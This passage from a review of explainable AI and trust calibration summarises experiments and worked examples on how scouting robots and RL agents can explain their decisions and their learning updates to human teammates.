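A warning about a system's limitations might seem more likely to calibrate trust than a justification of its answers. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this in a preregistered experiment, meaning that they had published their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. They asked 418 people in the UK to judge 15 AI predictions about whether a skin lesion was melanoma. With each image, participants saw the predicted risk, a score for how familiar the case was to the model, and a map of the image regions that influenced it. Before starting, they received one of five introductions:

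- **Low information.** No example predictions.
- **Positive examples.** Two predictions in which the model was confident.
- **Negative examples.** Two predictions in which it was unconfident.
- **Full disclosure.** One confident and one unconfident prediction.
- **Limitations.** The same as full disclosure, plus a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction.

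The researchers expected the limitations group, which had seen the model's weakness, to be the best calibrated. On scales from 0 to 100, this group rated its trust in individual predictions at about 73 on average, compared with 67 in the low-information group. But its trust didn't differ significantly from that of the full-disclosure group, so the examples may have caused some of the increase. The limitations and low-information groups also differed on a 30-item trust questionnaire at the end, but this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for participants' backgrounds and general tendency to trust.

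Ventura and colleagues measured calibration by comparing each person's average rating with six measures of the model's performance, such as its accuracy on the cases that person saw. The limitations and low-information groups differed on three of the six. This method has a weakness similar to that of compliance. If a model is right 80% of the time, someone who rates every prediction at 80 will look perfectly calibrated even if they never recognized a wrong one.

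Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, perhaps because the participants never learned the correct diagnoses. They also gave almost identical ratings for their trust in a prediction and for how trustworthy it was (a correlation of 0.93), so they may not have separated their own attitude from the quality of the prediction. The study did not record whether anyone would have acted on the predictions, so it provides no evidence about reliance.

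### When ratings and behaviour differ

*Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot* (Rosenthal and Carter, 2020) measured trust through attention. Sixty people played the video game Snake while a small robot drove across a map. They had to press a button whenever the robot entered a certain type of square, such as a comet on a map of space. Half of them also heard that the robot was programmed to avoid those squares. Each person watched three runs, each on a different map, and the robot made an error in two. The researchers reasoned that people who trusted the robot would watch it less and play more.

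On the first two maps, people who had heard the explanation tended to press more keys in the game and lose less often, but this difference had disappeared by the third map. The explanation did not significantly change how much they said they trusted the robot, so someone using only the questionnaire would have concluded that the explanation had no effect.

The evidence for this difference is modest. The effect of the explanation varied significantly from map to map, but the comparisons on individual maps were not significant. However, ratings and behaviour both changed with the robot's errors. People rated the robot as less trustworthy after an error, and they pressed keys more slowly around the time it happened. According to the paper's introduction, the questionnaires did not detect the errors, but its detailed results show that they did.

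The extra attention to the game is also hard to interpret. Playing more of the game did no measurable harm, since people reported errors quickly and accurately whether or not they had heard the explanation, but ignoring a robot that makes mistakes could still be a sign of too much trust.

In the scouting task, a person who overrules the robot may trust it more than one who obeys it. In *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2017), 105 people were given three missions with a robot whose camera couldn't detect gunmen. The robot gave some of them only its declaration and others its sensor readings or a confidence figure. After each mission, participants rated their trust in the robot's ability.

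Trust ratings matched behaviour to some extent, since people who followed the robot's first recommendation in a new mission had reported higher trust at the end of the previous one. But the people who reported the most trust had ignored the robot's mistaken recommendation and then followed its next, correct one. Those who had followed the mistaken recommendation reported no more trust than people who had ignored both.

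Trust also correlated more strongly with making correct decisions than with following the robot. Across the three missions, its correlation with the number of correct decisions rose from 0.26 to 0.35 to 0.54, while its correlation with compliance went from close to zero to 0.24 to 0.28. Wang and colleagues suggest that trust may depend less on believing that the robot is right than on understanding when it is right. The results fit that interpretation, but correct decisions also kept people from being injured and having to restart the mission, so success may have raised their trust whether or not they understood the robot.

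### Measuring trust in an agent that changes

In the earlier 100-case example, an update hurt a teammate who kept her old habits, and some measures would not detect that harm. Suppose the teammate who follows only the 12 correct recommendations keeps following the agent in the same 12 situations after an update. The agent has corrected its three old errors but now gets two of those 12 wrong.

| | Before the update | After the update |
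|---|---|---|
| Agent's right recommendations | 12 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Compliance | 80% | 80% |
| Right advice followed | 12 of 12 | 10 of 13 |
| Wrong advice followed | 0 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| Correct decisions | 15 | 10 |
| *T*, with one point per correct decision | 0 | 5 |

Her compliance hasn't changed, and her questionnaire answers may not have either if she hasn't noticed her mistakes. Combining the two rounds would also hide the problem, because she would appear to have followed 88% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice, as if fairly well calibrated throughout.

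Researchers therefore need to measure calibration before and after each update and restart the total for *T* each time. They also need to check any contextual bandit that advises people when to trust the agent, because it will have learned from the old version's mistakes.

The test should include cases that only the old version gets right and cases that only the new one gets right, since these show whether a teammate has noticed the change. Repeating the test later would show how long she takes to adjust. Researchers also need a comparison group whose agent stays the same, because people may improve with practice whether or not the agent changes.

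## How can an agent explain what it does now, and does that help?

Designers have built explanations of an agent's behaviour from the model it plans with, the values it assigns to its actions, and records of what it does. In experiments, some of these explanations helped people a great deal and others made no measurable difference.

### Sentences generated from the robot's model

Wang and colleagues wrote sentence templates for each part of the scouting robot's POMDP. The robot fills in the blanks from its current calculations, so nobody has to write an explanation for each building. In the earlier example, the camera showed nobody, its miss rate in the robot's model was 30%, and the robot put the chance of a threat at 17% and declared the building safe. For that building, templates like theirs would produce these sentences:

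| Part of the model | Sentence | How the robot fills it in | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | "I think the café is safe." | Names the declaration with the highest expected reward | How close the decision was |
| State | "I am 83% confident." | Inserts its belief that the building is safe | Which readings support that belief |
| Observations | "My camera shows no gunmen." | Looks up the phrase for each reading | How often the camera is wrong |
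| Sensor accuracies | "My camera misses 30% of gunmen." | Adds up the chances of every other reading when a gunman is there | How likely a gunman is in this building |
| Transition odds | "Without gear, you have a 17% chance of injury." | Weights the chance of injury in each possible state by its belief in that state | Why it accepts that risk |
| Rewards | "Gear would keep you safe but slow you down a little." | Computes the expected reward for each goal and picks a phrase for a gain or a loss | How much each goal counts |

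The robot can report only what its model contains. If the camera really misses half of all gunmen, the chance of a threat is 25%, but the robot will still report 17%, 83% and 30%. These figures are consistent with each other, so a teammate couldn't find the mistake by comparing them. The observation sentence would still be true, because it gives a reading rather than an estimate.

A confidence figure can mislead even when the model is correct. A robot that knew about the 50% miss rate would put the chance that this building is dangerous at 25%. It would call the building dangerous, because gear saves time on average when that chance is above 22%, but its confidence would be only 25%. A teammate who heard that figure might leave her gear off and lose 45 seconds on average instead of 40. If the robot gave her the chance of injury instead, she could weigh it against the time the gear takes.

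### Helping people work with a faulty camera

Wang and colleagues tested confidence figures and sensor readings in an online experiment in 2016. They recruited 160 people and analysed data from the 140 who finished. Each person went on three missions of eight buildings with the same robot. One version of the robot was always right, while the other sometimes declared a dangerous building safe because its camera failed to detect gunmen. Some robots only declared whether a building was safe, some added a confidence figure, and others added the readings from their chemical sensor, camera and microphone.

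With the faulty robot, the averages were:

| | No explanation | Confidence | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| Compliance | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Felt understanding of its decisions (1 to 7) | 3.66 | 5.51 | 5.71 |

Both explanations significantly improved every measure in the table except compliance. Trust in the faulty robot rose nearly to 6.39, the level of trust in the perfect robot without explanations. That increase alone could indicate overtrust, so participants' decisions are better evidence of whether their trust was calibrated.

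The faulty robot was wrong about 17% of the time, so a person who followed all its advice would have made about 83% correct decisions. Both groups with explanations did better than that, which means they overruled some of the wrong advice. The group averages give a rough idea of how much. If *a* is the share of right advice that people followed and *b* the share of wrong advice that they followed, then

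compliance = 0.83*a* + 0.17*b*

correct decisions = 0.83*a* + 0.17(1 − *b*).

Solving these for each group suggests that people without an explanation followed about 78% of the right advice and 57% of the wrong advice. People shown confidence figures followed about 96% of the right advice and 28% of the wrong advice, and those shown observations followed about 91% and a third. These are estimates, partly because people who were injured had to search some buildings again, but they suggest that both kinds of explanation improved calibration as well as trust.

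The explanations worked because the robot had another sensor that could reveal the camera's mistakes. When the camera showed nobody but the microphone picked up a suspicious conversation, a teammate who heard both readings had a reason to put on gear. The conflict also lowered the robot's confidence, so a teammate could learn to ignore its declarations when that confidence was below a certain level.

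An earlier version of the observation explanation left out the microphone. People who received this version from the faulty robot completed 43.0% of their missions, which Wang and colleagues found was not significantly better than with no explanation. Their trust was just as low, at 4.28. Even someone who realized that the camera was broken couldn't tell which empty-looking buildings held gunmen. In the study by Dzindolet and colleagues, by contrast, learning why an aid might err raised trust even when that trust was unwarranted. In the scouting task, an explanation raised trust only when it also helped people decide what to do.

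Two features of the experiment weaken this evidence. The researchers added the two successful explanations in a second round, after analysing a first round that included people without explanations, so differences between the rounds may have affected the results. They also report that everyone they excluded for incomplete data had received an explanation. If people who struggled were more likely to leave, the explanations would look better than they were.

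People's own success may also have raised their ratings of the robot. In *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) analysed data from an experiment with the same design and a later one with a robot trained by RL. The robots' readings followed a script, so differences in people's results came from their own choices. In the first experiment, people who made more correct decisions rated the robot as more benevolent and honest, even after the researchers accounted for its version and how often people followed it. Ratings of its ability showed no such effect, but only 78 people had answered all the ability questions.

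People who received confidence figures also felt that they understood how the robot made decisions, although the figures didn't explain how it worked. They had no way to learn that the camera was at fault. If someone had repaired it and the microphone had then failed, they would have had to rely on the robot to lower its confidence at the right times. People can therefore feel that they understand a robot even when they couldn't diagnose it or anticipate a new kind of error.

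With the perfect robot, neither explanation made a significant difference. People completed 77.4% of missions without an explanation, 94.7% with confidence figures and 91.7% with observations. Each group had only 21 to 30 people, so the study could have missed a real benefit. People also had less need for an explanation, because following the robot's recommendation was always the right choice.

### Separating the rewards

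Sometimes a teammate agrees with the robot about what is in a building but disagrees about what to do. Reward decomposition can show her why the robot prefers a different action. For each action, the agent keeps a separate value for each kind of reward rather than a single overall value, and it chooses the action with the highest total.

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that an injury in itself counts as another 180 seconds lost. If the chance of a threat is 17%, the values in seconds are:

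| Declaration | Lost time | Harm to the teammate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | −30 | −30 | −60 |
| Dangerous | −40 | 0 | −40 |

The robot would declare the building safe if it considered only time, but it declares the building dangerous because of the harm column. A teammate who sees this table can tell that the robot is being careful about her health and that its sensors haven't found anything new. A model-free robot could produce a similar table by recording lost time and injuries separately.

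But the table doesn't show where the 17% came from. If the robot has the wrong miss rate for its camera, both figures for "safe" will be wrong.

*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson et al., 2020) tested reward decomposition with 124 people and an RL agent that played a simple strategy game. Some people saw bars for the different types of reward the agent expected, some saw maps of the parts of the scene it was focusing on, and the rest saw both or neither. Only the people who saw both had significantly better mental models of the agent than those who saw neither. However, the people who saw both also had a much higher mental workload, and in some situations they were the worst at predicting the agent's next action.

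The units of an explanation may also matter. *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (2022) compared explanations giving an action's probability of success with ones giving its Q-value, the total reward the agent expects from the action. Non-experts rated the probability explanations higher, and they also preferred explanations that compared the action with an alternative. The scouting robot's teammates may therefore find "without gear, you have an 83% chance of avoiding injury" easier to use than "declaring this building safe has a value of −60". But the study's ratings can't show whether people made better decisions.

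### Fitting a decision tree to a policy

A policy learned without a model may be a large table or a neural network, neither of which is easy to put into words. One solution is to fit a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. For the scouting robot, a designer could do this in four steps:

1. Run the robot in many buildings and record its readings and declarations.
2. Find the question that best separates the buildings it called safe from those it called dangerous, such as "Did the sensor detect chemicals?"
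3. Repeat this within each group until the declarations in it are nearly all the same, or the tree reaches a size limit.
4. For a new building, follow the questions to an answer and turn the path into a sentence, such as "I think this building is dangerous because my sensor detected chemicals."

The fitted tree is a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the policy. It can match the robot almost perfectly in the recorded buildings and still describe it badly elsewhere. Suppose the designer records 200 buildings. The robot calls 100 of them dangerous because it detects chemicals or a gunman. The other 100 have no alarming readings. Of these, 95 are in a district where 40% of buildings hold gunmen, so the robot puts the chance of a threat at 17% and declares them safe. The other five are in a district where half the buildings hold gunmen. There, the same readings leave a threat probability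 of

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.15 / 0.65 ≈ 23%,

so the robot declares them dangerous. A tree that asks only about chemicals and gunmen gets these five wrong but matches the robot in 195 of 200 buildings, or 97.5%. If the team then moves to the more dangerous district, the tree will be wrong about every building without an alarming reading. A teammate who had learned the tree would expect to hear "safe" there and might think the robot was malfunctioning.

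A surrogate can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. If every recorded building with chemicals had a loading dock, the tree might check for docks instead of chemicals. The tree would still match the recorded declarations, but the robot would cite a feature it had never used. The tree also hides how close a decision was, because it labels a building "dangerous" whether the chance of a threat is 23% or 99%.

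Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, consider this mismatch a critical flaw of fitted trees. They favour differentiable decision trees, which are themselves the policy the agent learns. During training, the tree's questions have graded answers that the learning algorithm can adjust gradually. Afterwards, the designer converts them into yes-or-no questions. If the agent then acts on the converted tree, the explanation describes its real policy. However, the agent is limited to policies that fit in a readable tree, so it may perform worse.

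A language model can make the path through a tree easier to read. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that fits a tree to a policy, extracts the path for the current situation and has a language model explain the action from that path. The method needs neither fixed sentence templates nor a large collection of human-written explanations. But a fluent explanation still repeats any mistake in the tree, and the language model could add a plausible reason that isn't in the path.

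### Decision trees in the scouting task

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Human-Robot Teams* (Pynadath, Gurney and Wang, 2022) examines decision-tree explanations for a scouting robot. In the research group's experiment with a model-free robot, as Gurney and colleagues describe it, participants searched 45 buildings in a single mission. The robot built a decision tree from its current policy. One group of participants heard only the robot's declarations, and a second also heard its reasons, which came from the path through the tree. A third group heard these reasons and a learning explanation, in which the robot told them whether its last estimate had been wrong and whether it would give the same recommendation for the same readings in future. The robot worked out what it had learned by comparing its tree before and after each update.

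The group that received both kinds of explanation followed more recommendations and made more correct decisions than either of the other groups. The extra compliance seemed to come mainly from people following advice to leave their gear off. It was at least partly justified, because correct decisions also increased.

This result provides little evidence about the value of a decision tree on its own. Even for the learning explanation, the experiment couldn't separate the possible benefits of describing how the policy had changed, admitting mistakes and making a prediction about future advice. The task also remained difficult, since participants were right about only 29 of the 45 buildings on average.

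### Who can use a tree?

Tambwekar and Gombolay tested whether the format of an explanation affects people's ability to predict an agent. Their 231 participants watched eight-second clips of a simulated car on a three-lane highway and chose what it would do next. They answered four questions without an explanation and then four with one. Each person received the car's policy in one of four formats that contained the same information: a tree, a short computer program, a paragraph of text, or a simplified text with clearer formatting.

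People who saw the tree correctly predicted about 1.3 more of the four answers than those who saw the simplified text, and about 1.1 more than those who saw the original paragraph. Yet people rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree, so a designer relying on user ratings would have chosen a format that helped them predict less well. None of the formats had a significant effect on trust.

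The simplified text helped more with prediction, relative to the tree and the program, for people with less computer science experience. More experienced people saw less of an advantage in text over a program. Only 46 participants had any such experience, and they rated it themselves, so a designer should test the formats on the intended users before using these results to assign them.

Participants had also seen an introductory video in which the same policy led the car either to a finish line or into a crash. Those who saw the crash had a worse attitude to the agent, but they were no worse at using the explanation to predict its actions. A bad first impression may therefore make a teammate less willing to work with an agent even if she can understand it just as well. The effect on trust was unclear because the data didn't meet the assumptions of the statistical test.

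The explanations in this study were completely accurate, because the researchers took the car's policy from a collection of trees that people had specified. A tree fitted to a neural network might be just as easy to read but give worse predictions. The study also measured prediction rather than reliance.

A robot could also adapt its explanations to the person it works with. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions*, tested whether a 12-item questionnaire about people's general disposition to trust could predict how often they would follow a scouting robot. In two experiments, it did not. In the third, which had 148 participants and used the model-free robot, people with higher scores followed the robot less. Their first decision was a better predictor, as those who followed the first recommendation followed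 nearly 12% more of the remaining ones than those who did not.

Without asking any questions, a robot can observe whether a person follows its first recommendation. It could then give more detail if they ignore the recommendation. But the robot can't tell from one refusal whether the person distrusts it or has good reason to think it is wrong, so it shouldn't treat higher compliance as its goal.

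### Showing selected situations

A teammate can't watch an agent in every situation, but a designer can choose a few examples to show her. One method uses critical states, the situations where the choice of action matters most for the agent. The designer calculates the value of each action in many situations, picks the situations where the best action is far better than the others, and shows her what the agent does in them.

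In the scouting task, with only time at stake, the gap between the values of the two declarations depends on the chance of a threat:

| Chance of a threat | Value of "safe" | Value of "dangerous" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | −171 | −40 | 131 |
| 25% | −45 | −40 | 5 |
| 17% | −30 | −40 | 10 |

A summary based on these gaps would show buildings where the robot was almost certain of a threat and leave out the borderline cases, where a teammate is most likely to wonder about the robot's advice. It would also miss errors that the robot hasn't detected. Suppose a gunman is in a building but the camera doesn't detect him, and the robot puts the chance of a threat at 17%. The robot calculates a gap of 10 seconds, although calling the building "safe" will lose the team 140 seconds more than calling it "dangerous". Because the calculated gap is small, the situation that would best reveal the faulty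 camera wouldn't be classed as critical.

Seeing what agents do in critical states can still help people compare them. Tambwekar and Gombolay describe a 2018 experiment by Huang and colleagues in which people who saw what a car did in critical states were better at picking the superior of two policies. The experiment didn't directly test whether people could predict the car's actions. Choosing the better agent is useful before a mission, but during the mission a teammate has to decide when to follow the agent she already has.

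A second way to select examples is to use typical runs. This gives a better picture of everyday behaviour but may leave out rare failures. A designer who wants to calibrate trust could combine both kinds of example with cases where the agent was wrong. Identifying those cases requires a record of the correct answers.

### Summarizing a team of agents

Summaries are harder to produce when several agents act at once. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) proposes a method for teams in which each agent follows its own policy and sees only its surroundings. The method records the order in which each agent completes its tasks and combines these sequences in a diagram. An arrow from one task to another means that the first must come before the second in that run.

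Suppose robot A scans a school, robot B scans a bank, and the two then scan a warehouse together. Robot C scans a café on its own. The diagram has arrows from the school and the bank to the warehouse, but none between the school and the bank, because their order is unknown. The café isn't connected to any of them.

The method can also compare diagrams from many runs to answer questions about when agents do a task, why they don't do it under certain conditions, and what they do next. It uses "must" for known conditions and "may" where the order is uncertain. An answer about the warehouse could say that the robots must scan the school and bank first and may need to scan the café. Even with the cautious "may", mentioning the café could suggest a connection that doesn't exist.

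Boggess and colleagues compared their method with one designed for single agents, which they applied to each agent separately. In a study with 20 people, participants answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with the old ones. In a second study, 21 people answered more questions correctly with the new explanations for all three question types and rated those explanations higher, including for trustworthiness. Neither study had a group without explanations, so the results show that the new method is better than the old one but not how much more either helps than having no explanation.

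The researchers prove that each diagram correctly and completely represents a single run, but that guarantee doesn't extend to the next run. In their largest search-and-rescue test, with nine agents and seven tasks, 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams. In a warehouse test, the answer to a "when" question contained 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones. When agents act this independently, an accurate explanation may be too long or too vague to guide a teammate.

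### Explaining during fast teamwork

The scouting robot can explain itself while its teammate waits at the door, but in many teams the work doesn't pause for explanations. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) tested explanations in Overcooked-AI, a game in which a person and an agent cook together in a cramped kitchen. The agent's policy has two levels. A "Manager" chooses a subtask, such as putting an onion in a pot, and a "Worker" carries out the individual moves. The chosen subtask can serve as the explanation, so the designer doesn't need a surrogate.

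The Manager chooses again at every step, and continuous explanations overwhelmed people in pilot tests. The researchers therefore explained only at moments that mattered for coordination, such as when the player blocked the agent's way, and left at least six seconds between messages. In the main experiment, 14 people received no explanations, 14 read them and 10 heard them. Each person played four 80-second rounds.

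People without explanations scored 125 points on average and those with explanations scored 114, but the difference wasn't significant. Scores rose by about 11 points per round with audio explanations, 8 with text and 5 with none, but these differences weren't significant either. The study had too few participants to detect moderate effects, and most of them were experienced gamers, who may have gained less from simple messages. The results therefore can't establish whether explanations help or harm such teams.

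The participants' comments suggest two reasons an explanation might fail in a fast task. Several people in the text group didn't notice the messages until later rounds. The agent also sometimes changed its subtask partway through, so its actions no longer matched its message, even though the message came directly from the real policy. The agent could avoid some of these mismatches by waiting to send a message until its choice had stayed the same for several steps, but its teammate would then have less time to act on it.

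## How can an agent explain what it has learned?

A teammate can't tell from an explanation of one decision how the agent has changed since she last worked with it. Fallon and Blaha argue that a system that learns should also communicate how it learns. People should know that the system can learn, what input it needs from them, how quickly and smoothly it is likely to improve, how good it can become, and how well it has done so far.

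Their reasons are practical. If users don't know that a recommender system learns only from product ratings, they may never rate anything, and it won't improve. Some systems improve little or overcorrect at first, so users who expect steady improvement may give up too soon. Errors will also shock a user who expects perfect accuracy from a system that can't exceed 80%. When developers can't predict a system's progress, Fallon and Blaha recommend giving users access to its past results. They argue for these recommendations but don't test them.

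Designers of the scouting robot and the SAT model have worked together to apply the model to RL agents that plan with POMDPs. The model's three levels can also organize an explanation of what an agent has learned. Level 1 would cover the agent's new estimate, level 2 the experience behind it, and level 3 what the agent will now do differently.

### Updating the robot's model

Suppose the scouting robot moves to a district where half the buildings hold gunmen. As before, its camera never raises a false alarm and its other sensors give no information about gunmen. This time the robot stores its estimate of the camera's miss rate as a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a proportion. The distribution's two numbers work like counts of past misses and detections. The robot starts with Beta(1, 9), as if the camera had missed one gunman and detected nine, so it estimates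 the miss rate at 10%.

On the next mission the robot scans five buildings that hold gunmen, and the camera misses four of them. The teammate reports what she found inside, and the robot adds the new counts to the old ones:

Beta(1 + 4, 9 + 1) = Beta(5, 10), with a mean of 5/15 ≈ 33%.

The camera missed 80% of the gunmen on this mission, but the estimate rises only to 33% because the robot still gives weight to its earlier experience. The robot then recalculates the chance of a threat when the image is empty:

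- **Before the update:** (0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.05 / 0.55 ≈ 9%.
- **After the update:** (0.5 × 0.33) / (0.5 × 0.33 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.167 / 0.667 = 25%.

Gear saves time on average when the chance of a threat is above 22%, so the robot's advice for these buildings changes from "safe" to "dangerous".

The robot's advice only just changes. In this district, the advice depends on whether the estimated miss rate is above 2/7, or about 29%. If the camera had missed three of the five gunmen, the estimate would have been 4/15, or 27%, and the robot would have kept its old advice. If the camera detects the next three gunmen, the estimate will fall to 5/18, or 28%, and the advice will change back. The robot can find these cases by repeating the calculation with different counts, so it can tell a teammate how narrowly the advice changed and what would reverse it.

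### Turning the update into an explanation

A useful explanation of this update has four parts, and the robot can fill in each of them from its own calculations.

| Part | What the robot could say | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | "On the last mission, my camera missed four of the five gunmen." | The new counts |
| Change | "I have raised its estimated miss rate from 10% to 33%." | The means of the old and new distributions |
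| New behaviour | "In this district, I will now call a building dangerous even when my camera shows nobody." | Planning with each estimate and comparing the results |
| What stays the same | "If my camera shows a gunman, you can still rely on it. I still count gear as 40 seconds and an injury as 180." | The parts of the POMDP that the update left alone |

The last part keeps the teammate from drawing too broad a conclusion. If she hears only that the camera has been performing badly, she may also doubt it when it shows a gunman, even though it never raises false alarms.

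The robot can also use the distribution to answer most of Fallon and Blaha's questions. Before the mission, one miss would have raised the estimate from 10% to 18%. Now another miss would raise it only from 33% to 38%, so the robot can tell its teammate to expect smaller changes from now on. It can also explain the limit of what it can learn. A better estimate of the miss rate doesn't improve the camera, so the robot will never learn from that estimate which empty-looking buildings hold gunmen.

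The teammate has to report the gunmen that the camera detected as well as those it missed. If she reports only the ones who surprised her, the robot will record only misses, and its estimate of the camera's miss rate will climb towards 100% however good the camera is.

Even when its reports are complete, the robot can be wrong about the cause, because it can attribute its experience only to quantities in its model. Suppose the camera fails in the dark and works perfectly in the light, and that four of the five gunmen were in dark buildings. The robot's model has a single miss rate for all buildings, so the robot reports that its camera misses a third of gunmen. This report accurately describes what changed in the robot but doesn't identify what is wrong with the camera. In a district where 40% of buildings hold gunmen, the robot would estimate an 18% chance of a threat when the image shows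 no gunman, and call the building safe. In a dark building, the true chance would be 40%.

### The same change without a model

A model-free robot might store two values for buildings where the image is empty: −20 seconds for declaring "safe" and −40 for declaring "dangerous". After each outcome, it moves the value of the declaration it made a tenth of the way towards what happened. This fraction is its learning rate:

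new value = old value + 0.1 × (outcome − old value).

Two injuries, each costing 180 seconds, change the value of "safe" as follows:

- **First injury:** −20 + 0.1 × (−180 + 20) = −36.
- **Second injury:** −36 + 0.1 × (−180 + 36) = −50.4.

"Safe" still has the higher value after one injury, but after a second, "dangerous" does, so the robot changes its advice. This calculation doesn't refer to the camera, though. The values would be the same if the camera had broken, if more gunmen had moved into the district, or if the team had been unlucky. The robot could truthfully say, "You were injured twice after I called an empty-looking building safe. I now expect that advice to lose us 50 seconds instead of 20, so I will call such buildings dangerous."

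The robot should add that this change may outlast its cause. Three entries without an injury would bring the value of "safe" back up to about −37, but the robot has stopped declaring these buildings safe. Unless it explores, it will never collect that experience, even if someone repairs the camera. The model-based robot doesn't have this problem, because it learns about its camera whichever declaration it makes, as long as the teammate reports what she finds.

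In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) write that a trained agent can report at most that one action is better than another, but not why or how that came about. They propose that the agent keep extra records as it learns, including how often it has met each situation, what it did there and what happened next. With these records, the model-free robot could report that four of its last 20 "safe" declarations on an empty image had led to an injury, but it still could not explain why.

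Sequeira and Gervasio used such records to select short video clips of agents playing a game, and asked people to judge the agents' strengths and weaknesses from the clips. Clips that showed only good or only bad moments could give people false expectations. Clips of the situations an agent had encountered most and least often gave them a more accurate picture of its general ability. A learning explanation can also mislead if it lists only the failures that led to a change. The scouting robot's explanation should therefore mention the gunman its camera detected as well as the four it missed.

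An agent can also record the learning process itself. *Unveiling the Black Box* (2025) describes a framework for agents that carry out cybersecurity tasks. The framework tracks how the values of actions change during training, which past experiences the agent reuses most, and the temporal-difference error, which measures how far each outcome differed from what the agent expected. In the scouting example, these errors are −160 and −144 seconds, the amounts in brackets in the two updates. They show which outcomes changed the robot's preference and by how much. However, a large error shows only that an outcome was unexpected, and the cause could be a broken camera or bad luck.

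### Comparing the old and new policies

Many policies are neural networks whose individual numbers a teammate can't interpret. A designer can still save a copy of the old policy and compare its behaviour with the new one's.

Showing a summary of each policy may not be enough. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, point out that two good agents may treat the same situations as the most important and act identically in them. Their summaries would then look alike even if the agents behaved differently in many other places. Amitai and Amir's algorithm therefore looks for situations where the agents choose different actions. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) builds on this idea by also comparing what happens next. Applied to an update, its procedure would have four steps:

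1. Let the old policy act, and check at each step what the new policy would do.
2. When they choose different actions, run each policy from that situation for a fixed number of steps.
3. Record both runs and their outcomes.
4. Return control to the old policy and continue until the next disagreement.

For the model-based robot, the disagreements all involve empty images, and they depend on how many buildings in the district hold gunmen.

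| Buildings with gunmen | Chance of a threat, old estimate | Chance of a threat, new estimate | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4% | 13% | Still "safe" |
| 50% | 9% | 25% | Changes to "dangerous" |
| 80% | 29% | 57% | Still "dangerous" |

More precisely, the limits are about 46% and 74%. In districts outside that range, the teammate can keep the habits she formed with the old robot. She wouldn't learn this from hearing that the camera's estimated miss rate has risen to 33%.

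The comparison doesn't show why the advice changed, though. Suppose the robot had kept its 10% estimate and a designer had told it to count an injury as about 507 seconds lost instead of 180. Its advice when the image was empty would have changed in exactly the same districts. A teammate who saw only the disagreements couldn't tell whether the robot had lowered its estimate of the camera's reliability or given more weight to her safety.

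The procedure can also miss disagreements, because the old policy determines which situations the team reaches. If the new policy would lead the team into different situations, the designer can find disagreements there only by running the comparison again with the new policy in control.

Which examples an agent should show depends on what the teammate needs to judge. Solomon and colleagues found that the board people had just corrected was a poor basis for judging a policy overall but the best one for judging whether the agent had improved on that board. A teammate who has just corrected a mistake may therefore want to see that case again.

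Designers sometimes compare explanations of the old and new policies instead of the policies themselves. The model-free scouting robot, for example, compared its decision trees from before and after an update. But if a designer fits each tree to a different set of recorded buildings, the new tree may check for loading docks where the old one checked for chemicals, even if the policy hasn't changed. The robot would then wrongly report that it had started paying attention to loading docks.

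An explanation model that learns alongside the agent can also fall behind the agent's changes. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested models that estimate how much each feature of a situation contributes to an agent's behaviour or results. The models' errors rose sharply when the agent's policy changed quickly, which is when a teammate would most need an accurate explanation. Training the explanation models more often per agent update reduced these spikes in most tests.

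Developers can also look inside the network. *REVEAL-IT* (2024) displays the connections that changed most in training and links them to the subtask the agent was practising, such as finding or picking up an object. This may help developers see which skills share parts of the network. But a large change may not alter any action, and the display may leave out a small change that reverses a close decision.

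### Tracing a change to particular experiences

Data attribution tries to identify which training experiences influenced a model's behaviour. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe *A Snapshot of Influence* as the first study of data attribution for online RL, in which the agent alternates between collecting experience and updating its policy. They worked with PPO, a widely used training algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in each round.

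Each recorded experience pushes the policy's parameters, the numbers that determine its choices, in some direction. The method checks whether that push also makes a chosen action more likely. It multiplies the push on each parameter by how much raising that parameter increases the action's probability, then adds up the results.

Suppose a simple scouting policy has one parameter for empty images and one for dark buildings, and raising either makes the robot more likely to declare a building with that feature dangerous. A teammate asks why the robot called a dark building with an empty image dangerous. Raising either parameter by 1 has an effect of 1 on that declaration, so each experience's score is the sum of its pushes on the two parameters.

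| Experience | Push on "empty image" | Push on "dark" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury in a dark building after an empty image | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Injury in a well-lit building after an empty image | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unneeded gear in a dark building after an empty image | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The robot could then answer, "The injury in the dark warehouse did the most to make me call this building dangerous." In practice, each push also depends on how much better or worse the action seemed than the agent's usual choice.

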